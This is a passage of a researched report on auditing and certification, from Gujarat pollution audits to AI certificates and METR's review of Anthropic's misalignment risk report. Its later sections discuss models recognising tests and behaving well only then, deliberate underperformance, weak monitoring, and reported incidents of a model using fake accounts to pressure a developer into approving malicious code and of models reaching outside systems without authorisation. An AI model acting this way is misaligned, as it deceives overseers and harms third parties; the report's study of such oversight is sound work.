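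The system had safeguards much like those for notified bodies. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify auditors who cheated. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row.

Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees, or about $480, for an audit. Properly auditing a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry sued to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator ignored them, and lost.

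### What the researchers changed

The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a reformed system and left 240 in the ordinary one. The reform had four parts:

1. *Random assignment.* The researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to accept it.
2. *Fixed pay.* Auditors received 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool that the researchers had raised, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
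3. *Repeat measurements.* Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20 per cent of the readings, for the same pollutants at the same places. They came unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor.
4. *Pay for accuracy.* In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers calculated (*a* − *b*)/*s* for each pollutant, where *a* is the auditor's reading, *b* is the college's reading and *s* is the standard deviation of the colleges' readings for that pollutant. They averaged the results for water and air separately, then averaged those two figures. A score of zero meant that the auditor's readings matched the college's on average.

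Late in the second year, the colleges also remeasured a sample of plants in the ordinary system. The auditors there did not expect this, and the results did not affect their pay.

### What auditors reported and what the colleges found

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the auditor's reading and the college's, in standard deviations | −0.30 | about −0.09 |
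| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | about 85% | about 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the colleges | 56% | about 62% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit (75 to 100 per cent of it), according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |

In the ordinary system, auditors overstated compliance by 29 percentage points. The reform cut this by roughly 80 per cent, to about 5 points. The readings for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, suggest that auditors chose figures just under the limit because these showed compliance without looking suspiciously low.

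Auditors arranged their visits in advance, but that probably explains little of the gap between their readings and the college's. A plant could have run its filters on the day of the visit and switched them off later, in which case an honest auditor would have recorded less pollution than the college did. But plants in the reformed system could have done the same, and most of the gap disappeared there.

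Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants in the reformed system. The firms could report violations, so more training alone would probably not have fixed the ordinary system. Some false reporting continued under the reform, as the remaining cluster of particulate readings below the limit shows.

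### Cleaner plants, mainly the dirtiest

About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system than at the others. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, but the 0.05 difference in air pollution could have been due to chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the economists' research network, reports a 28 per cent reduction for air and water combined, which obscures the difference between the two.

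The overall estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the ordinary system, and it drops to 0.11 if the most extreme 1 per cent of readings are capped. However, the researchers had good reason to think those readings were genuine, because the plants had long records of violations.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, probably because an honest report put them at much greater risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

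### Which part did the work

The experiment shows that the reform package worked in these two regions over two years. It cannot show which part mattered most, because every plant in the reformed system got every part. In particular, it does not isolate the effect of who pays, because the reform also took away the plant's choice of auditor, nearly doubled the fee and introduced checks.

Duflo and colleagues doubt that the parts of the reform would work well separately. Without checks, auditors could take a higher fee and still invent readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, those with a reputation for leniency would keep winning customers despite the checks. And an auditor assigned at random would still skip measurements if the fee did not cover them.

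Some evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus had an effect. When it began, reported pollution in the reformed system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to its previous trend. But the researchers also drew new auditors for the plants at the start of that year, so the bonus may not explain the whole jump.

Gujarat adopted a modified version statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, software now assigns auditors at random, and the guidelines require checks on their work. Plants still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price, and they can no longer choose a lenient auditor. J-PAL gives no figures for how accurately auditors have reported since then.

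India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has also made random assignment a national rule. Its regulation leaves fees to later guidelines and lists audits assigned by the company among an auditor's tasks, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. In March 2026 the government appointed an agency to run the scheme, according to the National Productivity Council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*. In late May the council was still saying that application forms for auditors would be available soon. Experts also warn that state pollution boards have limited capacity to penalise offenders, according to Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). If so, plants may have little reason to respond to honest audits.

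### What else changes an auditor's findings

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016), a much larger study, analysed 16,795 inspections of labour conditions at 5,819 factories that supply international brands. One auditing company carried out all the inspections, in 66 countries, between 2004 and 2009. The average inspection recorded 6.5 violations. The researchers compared inspections of the same factory and adjusted for other differences, such as the number of auditors.

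| Difference between inspections | Change in recorded violations |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 0.6 fewer |
| At least one auditor had inspected the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The team's best-trained member had taken one more auditing course | 0.14 more |
| The team was all female, instead of all male | 0.35 more |
| The team was mixed, instead of all male | almost 0.5 more |

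Teams with longer-serving auditors also found more violations, though the gain shrank with each additional year of service. A graduate degree made no detectable difference. This gives AI certifiers a reason to ask what assessors have learned about testing models, as well as what they studied at university.

These results are weaker evidence than the experiment. Nobody remeasured anything, so a longer list of violations could reflect better detection or stricter judgement. The company did not assign auditors at random, though it told the researchers that it chose them mainly by language skills, availability and the need for a qualified lead auditor.

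The effect of payment is still informative, because the brands nearly always decided who would pay. Factories that paid usually had much less control over the audit than the Gujarat plants did, and their inspections recorded only about 8 per cent fewer violations than inspections someone else paid for. The two studies measure different things, but together they suggest that letting a client choose its assessor may do more harm than letting it pay.

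### From smoke to software

The repeat measurements in Gujarat were cheap, costing about $520 for a year's travel, sampling and laboratory work at one plant. The same method would suit ship surveys, since a second surveyor can measure the thickness of the same steel plates.

Repeat testing of a narrow detector is possible but more expensive. A second assessor could test the ship-detection camera from the VerifAI study on a new set of hidden images and compare the miss rates. Retesting a frozen model has one advantage over retesting a chimney, because the model does not change between the two tests.

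Much of the other work on AI systems, such as judging whether HiNAS Control avoids other ships properly, produces no number to compare. A bonus for matching a second expert's opinion would encourage assessors to guess what that expert will say.

Planted faults could partly replace the second measurement. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something and watches whether the monitor reports it. An accreditation body could do this by giving a certifier a file with a known fault, such as test images copied into the training data. It would know what the certifier should report without paying for a second assessment. This would test certifiers only on faults someone had thought to plant, and a certifier might work harder on a file that looked like a test.

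Random assignment and fixed fees don't require a second measurement, so they would be easier to apply to AI than checks that do. But the researchers' reasoning suggests that they would achieve less without those checks. They might also help less where fees already cover the cost of the work and assessors are less corrupt to begin with.

### Other remedies

Compulsory rotation of auditors is the most familiar remedy. *Monitoring the Monitors*, the researchers' earlier summary of the factory study (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance), argues that the results support it. Every six years, California makes companies change the firm that verifies their greenhouse gas emissions. Three former heads of the US securities regulator recommended compulsory rotation for financial auditors in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it. Gujarat's ordinary system already limited a firm to three consecutive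 years at a plant, but auditors still misreported on a large scale. The plant chose the replacement, so a new auditor had the same reason to be lenient.

Governments have also restricted what auditors may sell to the companies they audit. US law limits the other services that financial auditors may sell to these clients, and India's new rules forbid environmental auditors to audit their own earlier work. Short and colleagues cite research in which auditors were more lenient when they had lucrative opportunities to sell other services. Even if those sales are banned, auditors still have a financial reason to keep the client, because it pays the audit fee. Some professions therefore also limit how much of a firm's income may come from one client, typically to 10 or 15 per cent, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

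Public oversight of auditors is closer to the repeat measurements in Gujarat. Since 2002, a non-profit board has decided who may audit listed companies in the United States, and it can investigate and fine those auditors. Paying auditors from pooled fees is rarer, though *Outsider Oversight* (2022) suggests it for auditors of AI. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform in any country that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

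### The case for client payment

Defenders of client payment argue that reputation keeps a certifier honest, because its certificates lose their value if buyers and insurers learn that it is lenient. There is some evidence for this even in Gujarat, where auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. A few large certifiers should also have more to lose from a damaged reputation than many small audit firms. But the US credit rating market had only a few large agencies before the financial crisis, and Duflo and colleagues conclude from such cases that having only a few large firms is not enough without regulatory oversight. TÜV Rheinland also had a reputation to protect, but it did not check PIP's gel purchases.

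A better argument for letting companies choose their certifiers is that they may share trade secrets more readily with a certifier they have chosen and bound by contract. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) warns that having a public body appoint private auditors can cause delays, and that those auditors may see less evidence than a public authority could demand. Legislation can solve part of this problem. India's rules, for example, let auditors enter a site, take samples and obtain documents when the government assigns the audit.

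Client payment also saves public money, and it seems fair that a company should pay to have its own product checked. But saving public money doesn't require letting the client choose its auditor. Gujarat's statewide scheme charges plants for audits without giving them that choice, and the EU's AI Act does the same for companies whose systems the Commission assigns to a notified body for assessment.

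The best reason to let clients choose their certifier is that they may know which one understands their technology. A random draw could send an expert on ship engines to assess a neural network. Regulators could limit the draw to assessors qualified for the technology, but for some kinds of AI there may be only one or two qualified assessors.

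## Certificates for AI companies and AI agents

Developers of AI models and agents mostly choose and pay their own certifiers, as factories in Gujarat did before the reform. No law requires the certificates in this section, but companies buy them because business customers want evidence that an outsider has checked the AI. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages its AI. An AIUC-1 certificate covers a particular AI agent, which is software that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as answering a customer and issuing a refund.

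### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks

ISO and IEC published the 42001 standard in late 2023. It sets requirements for an *AI management system*, the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation decides what AI to build or use and how to handle the risks. The organisation sets its own objectives, assesses its risks and lists the controls it chooses in a *statement of applicability*, which also defines what the certificate covers. DNV-RP-0671 excludes these organisational matters.

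The audit has two stages, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. Auditors first review the documents and the design of the management system, then check whether it works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year in between.

Suppose a chatbot company has a rule that a named manager must approve every new model after a risk assessment. In stage 1, an auditor reads the rule. In stage 2, the auditor asks for the approval records of recent releases and interviews the manager. If the records match the rule, the company has followed its process, and the auditor would not need to test the chatbot itself. The approved model might still give false medical advice in one answer out of fifty, if the company had assessed that risk and accepted it.

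Like other management system certificates, an ISO 42001 certificate is not evidence of how reliable or dangerous a product is. The standard "does not regulate AI outputs or mandate specific technical approaches", according to *Understanding ISO 42001* (Manimbo, 2026). Manimbo leads the ISO and AI practice at Schellman, a US firm that sells these audits.

### Which developers hold it

Anthropic (2025) announced in January 2025 that it had obtained accredited ISO 42001 certification for its AI management system. It described this as independent validation that it had a framework to identify, assess and mitigate risks, which is accurate because the standard requires such a framework. The certifier was Schellman, according to Times of AI's *Anthropic Achieves ISO 42001 for Responsible AI Governance*. In 2026 the evaluation group METR carried out a different exercise, an outside check of Anthropic's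 claims about its models' behaviour.

Cloud companies hold certificates for named services. Schellman also certified Amazon's cloud division, AWS, which tells customers that building on its services does not make them "automatically certified by association." Microsoft has a certificate from the certifier Mastermind that covers Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, through which Microsoft offers AI models to developers. A separate certificate covers Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word and Excel, and customers can read both that certificate and the audit report.

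OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists certificates and audit reports on security and privacy, including SOC 2, an auditor's report on a service company's controls. ChatGPT Enterprise, the programming assistant Codex and the company's developer platform all have them. OpenAI does not list ISO/IEC 42001 there, but this doesn't mean its models are riskier than Anthropic's, because neither company's certificates measure model risk.

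### Rules for the certifiers

A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the firms that certify companies under 42001. It came out in July 2025, according to iTeh's *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), so Anthropic's certifier did its first audit before these requirements existed. India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces many of these requirements in its checklist for certifiers, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

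To stay independent, a certifier may not advise its 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name, or recommend specific solutions to the problems it finds. It may not outsource audits to another firm, and it must have insurance or similar cover in proportion to its clients' turnover.

The competence rules are less demanding. Each auditor needs a university-level education, four years of work in information technology or data protection, and at least 24 hours of relevant training. Only one year of experience has to relate to AI. The team as a whole must understand machine learning and the client's kind of AI. Until a transition period ends in 2027, a team leader may substitute information security audits for the three AI management audits the standard otherwise requires. One year's experience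 may be enough to check approval records, but an auditor would need far more to judge whether a developer's tests for dangerous abilities were sound.

Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client will withhold anything, such as source code or raw data. If the auditors can't do their job without the withheld material, the audit can't go ahead. The certifier decides whether the auditors need the material, and it loses the fee if it insists on access and the client refuses.

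Accreditation bodies enforce these rules. On the Indian form, the certifier names the document that shows how it meets each clause, and assessors mark the clause yes or no and add comments. Accreditation staff may also observe an audit. A certifier that fails can lose its accreditation and the international recognition that makes its certificates useful to a company like AWS, so it has good reason to keep its procedures in order. But the accreditation body examines the certifier's procedures and the certifier examines the developer's, so a developer can be certified without anyone outside the company testing its model.

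### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 requires tests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US start-up, launched it in 2025. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) reports that the company raised $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic.

The July 2026 release has 51 requirements, some of them optional, in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. For example, a company should limit which tools its agent can use, keep logs of what the agent does and have a plan for when the agent causes harm. AIUC submitted the requirements to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, with its *Response to Consultation*.

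Six of the requirements call for outside testing at least every three months. Testers try to manipulate the agent with hostile instructions, provoke harmful or off-topic answers, catch it inventing facts and get it to misuse its tools. They also test for risks specific to the customer. A certificate lasts a year, during which the company must keep up the quarterly tests. Mindgard, which sells security testing, notes that AIUC has not published a procedure for handling a failed test.

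AIUC-1's requirements are weakest on the largest harms. To show that an agent will not help someone make a biological or nuclear weapon or carry out a cyber attack, a company should supply test results from the developer of the underlying model. The company may add its own monitoring, but the standard doesn't call for an outside test, so it relies on the developer's own reporting for these risks.

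Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks:

1. AIUC compares the company's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard.
2. AIUC helps the company fill the gaps, including by updating policies and adding technical safeguards.
3. AIUC tests the agent.
4. An accredited auditor, such as Schellman, examines the evidence and judges whether the company meets the standard.

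AIUC then reviews the material and issues the certificate. Sensiba, another auditing firm, says that auditors must review the agent's code, settings and logs. A 42001 audit does not have to examine the product this closely.

### What the tests can show

Certified companies tend to advertise how many tests their products went through. KPMG reports more than 900 technical tests of its agent platform, aIQ Capture. UiPath, which sells automation software, reports more than 2,000 scenarios for a suite that includes its Agents and Autopilot products. The voice AI company ElevenLabs went through more than 5,000 simulations, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. Intercom, which makes customer service software, and Fieldguide (2026), whose agents help auditors, also hold certificates.

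A buyer needs to know how many tests the agent failed, and should ask for the pass and fail rates, which ElevenLabs explains the process produces for each category of risk. Mindgard adds that 5,000 scenarios are not 5,000 different attacks, because many are variations on the same one.

AIUC's founders, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, said in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Underwriting Superintelligence* that up to 25 per cent of certain kinds of attack typically succeed in the first round. They said this rate often falls by 90 per cent after the company adds safeguards. The interview's host has invested in AIUC.

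This is a large improvement, but an attack success rate of 25 per cent would still only fall to 2.5 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also adapt. The host cited research in which human testers got past every defence they faced, and Kvist replied that deciding when to stop testing is a judgement about cost and confidence.

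Kvist also says that much of the standard concerns disclosure, so that a hospital and a retailer can each decide what risk to accept. That is reasonable for products with such different uses, but it means two certified agents can have very different failure rates, and a buyer who looks only for the certificate will miss the difference.

### One company in most of the roles

| Role | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
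|---|---|---|
| Writes the standard | International committees | AIUC, with outside contributors |
| Approves the auditors | Accreditation bodies | AIUC |
| Helps the client fill gaps | Not the certifier | AIUC |
| Tests the product | Not required | AIUC |
| Audits the evidence | The certifier | A firm chosen by the client |
| Issues the certificate | The certifier | AIUC |
| Earns money from related insurance | No one in the scheme | AIUC |

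In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser describes the certification's conflicts of interest. AIUC gains when more companies pass, because certification leads to insurance sales. The client also chooses its auditor and which agent to submit. He warns that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports.

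AIUC departs most clearly from normal practice by helping clients fill gaps. If it were a certifier under ISO/IEC 42006, it could not help a client rewrite its policies and then certify them. The help probably makes agents safer, and a separate auditor examines the result. But that auditor depends on AIUC for accreditation, so it may hesitate to report that AIUC's remedy was inadequate.

Clients also help write the standard. UiPath is a "Founding Technical Contributor" to AIUC-1, according to CIO Influence. Schellman audited UiPath for both certificates, and Schellman's chief executive praised UiPath in the announcement reported by IT Brief UK. She did the same for Fieldguide. Appearing in a client's publicity makes it more awkward for an auditor to find fault the following year, though this doesn't show that any audit was lenient.

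### Why an insurer might want an honest audit

AIUC answers these objections by saying that it loses money if it certifies bad agents. Kvist and Dattani point to fire insurance in Philadelphia, where Benjamin Franklin's company paid for burned houses from 1752 and so had reason to set building standards and inspect homes. By their account, insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories in 1900 to test electrical products for the same reason. Kvist told Fortune (2025) that independent bodies, not Toyota itself, crash-test its cars.

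The argument has force because an insurer that accepts a false audit pays the resulting claims, whereas a credit rating agency that overrated a bond before the 2008 financial crisis did not have to repay the investors. An insurer can also charge careless companies more, and it has little reason to demand useless precautions, since these would drive away customers.

AIUC, however, designs and prices the policies for established insurance companies, which pay the claims. Its income from the policies depends on how profitable they are. If claims are high, it earns less or nothing from them, and Kvist says insurers would stop working with it. But it collects certification fees, typically five or six figures a year, whether or not anything goes wrong. The founders also expect some uses of AI to need testing but no insurance. AIUC would risk only its reputation on those certificates, because an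 uninsured agent can't produce a claim.

The incentive also depends on losses being frequent enough to reveal a bad audit. An insurer soon finds out if an agent wrongly issues refunds every week, but if a failure is expected only once a century, AIUC and its auditors could collect fees for decades before anyone discovered that the tests were poor.

Policy limits further weaken an insurer's incentive to prevent very large losses. A hypothetical accident with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and $10 billion in damage has an expected damage of $10 million a year. If the policy pays at most $50 million, the insurer's expected cost is $50,000 a year, so its incentive to prevent the accident is 1/200 of society's. Many agents also run on the same few models, so one fault could lead to claims on hundreds of policies at once. AIUC itself warns that relying on a few assurance providers or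 test methods can cause "correlated false confidence".

Kvist proposes nuclear power as the model for such risks. US plant operators must carry insurance and accept liability for their suppliers' faults, while the government covers damage above a cap, which Kvist puts at $15 billion. Private insurers then have a reason to inspect the plants even though they could never pay for the worst accident. A similar arrangement for AI would be better than having no insurer. But an insurer gains nothing by preventing the part of a loss that exceeds the cap, so a public authority would still have to set the requirements for catastrophic risks and check that they are met.

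### Reading one certificate

ServiceNow, which sells software for running office processes, holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The company describes the certificate's scope as "limited to the Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) supporting ServiceNow AI". The scope includes agents and tools that use ServiceNow's own models or other companies' models. A bank might consider using one of these agents to reset staff passwords, for example.

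| The bank's question | What it can infer |
|---|---|
| Does ServiceNow have a process for managing the risks of its agents? | Yes, and an outside auditor has examined it |
| Was the auditor independent? | Probably, if the certifier holds accreditation, which the bank should check |
| Has ServiceNow considered the risks of using other companies' models? | It should have, because auditors must check that the risk assessment includes outside services |
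| Have those companies managed their own risks well? | Nothing; their processes are outside the scope |
| Is this particular agent covered? | Only if it falls within the current scope, which a newly launched agent may not |
| Will the agent be safe with the bank's own settings and data? | Nothing |
| How often will it reset a password for an impostor? | Nothing |

ISO/IEC 42006 addresses some of these misunderstandings by requiring each certificate to identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on, and to state that it does not authorise the holder to label its products. The bank could ask for the statement of applicability and the results of the latest surveillance audit.

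The bank would need a test to answer the last question. If it staged 300 independent attempts by impostors and the agent refused them all, the bank could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 attempts of that kind would succeed.

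## METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor AIUC-1 requires an outsider to test a model for the most serious dangers, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A few outside groups have begun to examine developers' claims about such dangers, including METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models.

In October 2026, three METR researchers assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

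### The argument under review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models the company had by 15 July, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased one that it refers to as Model 2. The section on misalignment resembles an assurance case and makes eight claims:

1. The models probably lack strong *covert capabilities*, roughly the ability to do serious harm unnoticed.
2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is low.
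3. Severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and that Anthropic has missed, is low.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
6. Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent one from the misalignment in claim 3.
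7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which a catastrophe could happen.
8. The risk that someone deliberately builds misalignment into a model is low.

Anthropic supports the third claim with four arguments. It rates two of them as showing that hidden misalignment is "unlikely" and the other two as showing only that it is "somewhat unlikely", but concludes that together they make it "very unlikely". Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they would fail for different reasons. But two of these arguments, experience with earlier models and the tests of the current ones, both assume that serious misalignment would have been detected, so both fail if a model can hide it.

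Anthropic had previously rated the risk "very low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it raised the rating because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests but said its arguments "likely still support" the lower one. Raising the rating was prudent, but if the incidents justified it, the arguments for "very low" probably leave something out.

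### What METR could read

METR received Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contains material that the public version omits. METR based its review only on that document, without interviewing staff or running new tests on the models. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as "relatively lightweight".

Anthropic also had Mythos 5, one of the models the report covers, review the report, and included that review in it. Anthropic gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, so it could compare the report with the company's records, which METR could not do.

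Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report. This affects claims 5 and 6, because Anthropic relies partly on monitoring to catch a misaligned model before it does serious harm. Readers of the public report have METR's warning, but they can't see the examples to judge how serious the weakness is.

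### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

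An earlier METR review shows how a conclusion can be true even if the argument for it fails. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of Anthropic's evidence was an internal survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the small sample and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

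METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the evidence in that report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field since its release.

How long a risk stays low depends on why it is low. If a model is safe because it is well aligned, a more capable model that is equally well aligned may also be safe, but if it is safe only because it is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a more capable model may not be.

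The margin may already be shrinking. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed, and the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects that take several weeks.

METR's doubt about the methods is more serious than a complaint about missing detail. If Anthropic's methods would also have led to a "low" rating for a more dangerous model, the rating is weak evidence that this model's risk is low.

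A classification society could not issue a certificate on such grounds. Even if a surveyor believed that a ship would survive its next voyage, they would have to refuse it a certificate if the strength calculations were inadequate. METR was not certifying anything, so it could publish both its agreement and its criticism.

### When a model may recognise the test

Several of Anthropic's claims depend on how its models behave in tests. One limitation the report lists is that *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, may be more common than Anthropic believes.

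An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is misaligned. A well-aligned model always passes the test, while a misaligned one passes only 5 per cent of the time. The chance that a model which has passed is misaligned is

*pL* / (*pL* + 1 − *p*),

where *p* is the initial chance of misalignment and *L* is the chance that a misaligned model passes. With *p* = 0.1 and *L* = 0.05, the result is about 0.6 per cent, so the test is very informative.

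Suppose there is also an 80 per cent chance that a misaligned model can recognise this kind of test and will behave well whenever it does. *L* rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.81, and the chance of misalignment after a pass is about 8.3 per cent, barely below the original 10. A model that recognises the first test will probably recognise similar ones, so the chance of misalignment stays above 8 per cent however many it passes.

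The ship-detection camera does not pose this problem because it processes a test image just as it would process the same image at sea and has no goal that passing the test would further.

A closer parallel is the PIP implant factory, where staff knew when the inspectors were coming. An unannounced test may not be enough for a language model, which might infer from an artificial task or an oddly tidy set of files that nobody would really be affected.

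During tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness that they were being tested. Either could produce the same good scores, so more tests of the same kind would not settle the question.

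A model can also mistake reality for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. A model that believes an attack is an exercise may do things it would otherwise refuse, so bad behaviour in a test is also hard to interpret. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks did not reveal misalignment this severe.

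Assessors can partly avoid the problem by studying what models do in real work, or by reading the reasoning models write before they act. Real work gives useful evidence only if it is monitored well, which METR doubted in this case. Written reasoning can become less reliable if training rewards a model for how its reasoning looks, because the model may learn to leave out whatever the grader dislikes. Zvi highlights in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, that Anthropic exposed its models' reasoning to this pressure "quite a lot".

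A model that recognises a test could distort the evidence on its capabilities too, by deliberately performing poorly. This would probably be harder to sustain than behaving well in tests, because the model would also have to hide its abilities from the many people who use it for demanding work.

### METR's money, terms and ties

Unlike most of the certifiers in the earlier cases, METR does not receive a fee from the developer. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic's Bowman wrote that METR had "no financial relationship" with the company when it reviewed Anthropic's first such report in 2025. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*.

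OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have supported METR's work in kind by giving it access to models and tokens, the units in which developers meter model use. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR can't be fully independent operationally, because nobody can test an unreleased model without its developer's permission.

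Anthropic paid no fee for the review, but it chose METR and could have chosen another reviewer or none. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that letting clients choose their assessor may do more harm than having them pay for the assessment.

For the October review, Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the text. It did neither, so the published review is complete. Anthropic commented on a draft, and Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes to the wording and improved a point of method but did not change their conclusions. A right of veto can still distort the public record, because readers may never learn of a review that a developer has blocked.

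Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant would normally have to withdraw from auditing people they had lived with or dated.

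METR criticised Anthropic's argument bluntly despite these ties, so the stronger objection is that it lacks authority. Unlike a notified body, METR cannot keep a product off the market. If it publishes an unfavourable opinion, Anthropic can still release the model.

### What other reviews had access to

METR has also assessed other developers, with very different levels of access. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received redacted and unredacted drafts from Anthropic and could request information from many parts of the company. METR admitted that it had to take many answers on trust, and that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

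METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning. They could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the report.

| Date | What METR assessed | What it had |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic's first report on sabotage by its models | Unredacted drafts, other internal material and answers from the company |
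| February to March 2026 | Risks from AI agents inside four developers | Internal models, their reasoning and non-public evidence |
| March 2026 | Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents | Three weeks for one person to try to defeat part of it |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5, before release | Remote access to the model and a little extra information |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's claim about misalignment | The internal risk report |
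| October 2026 | OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents | Three weeks for two people, one of them from Redwood Research |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's claim about automated research | The private risk report and extensive non-public data |

Both attempts to defeat monitoring systems revealed new vulnerabilities. Like hardware-in-the-loop testing of ships, such attempts can show the developer how a safeguard fails.

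Reviews have also led Anthropic to correct its own records. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for incidents in which Claude had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests, and found three. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth in a set it had missed in the first search. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no others as severe.

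Developers may revise a report while METR is still reviewing it. When this happened with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) published reviews of both the February and March versions, so readers could see what METR had thought of the original.

### More access and more redactions

On 15 October 2026, five days before METR published the misalignment review, Anthropic announced that it was giving METR much wider access for future work. Six METR employees now have desks and equipment at the company and can use internal tools much as its own risk assessors do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic gave up its veto over their findings, but it can still require redactions within predefined categories, and it decides what falls within them.

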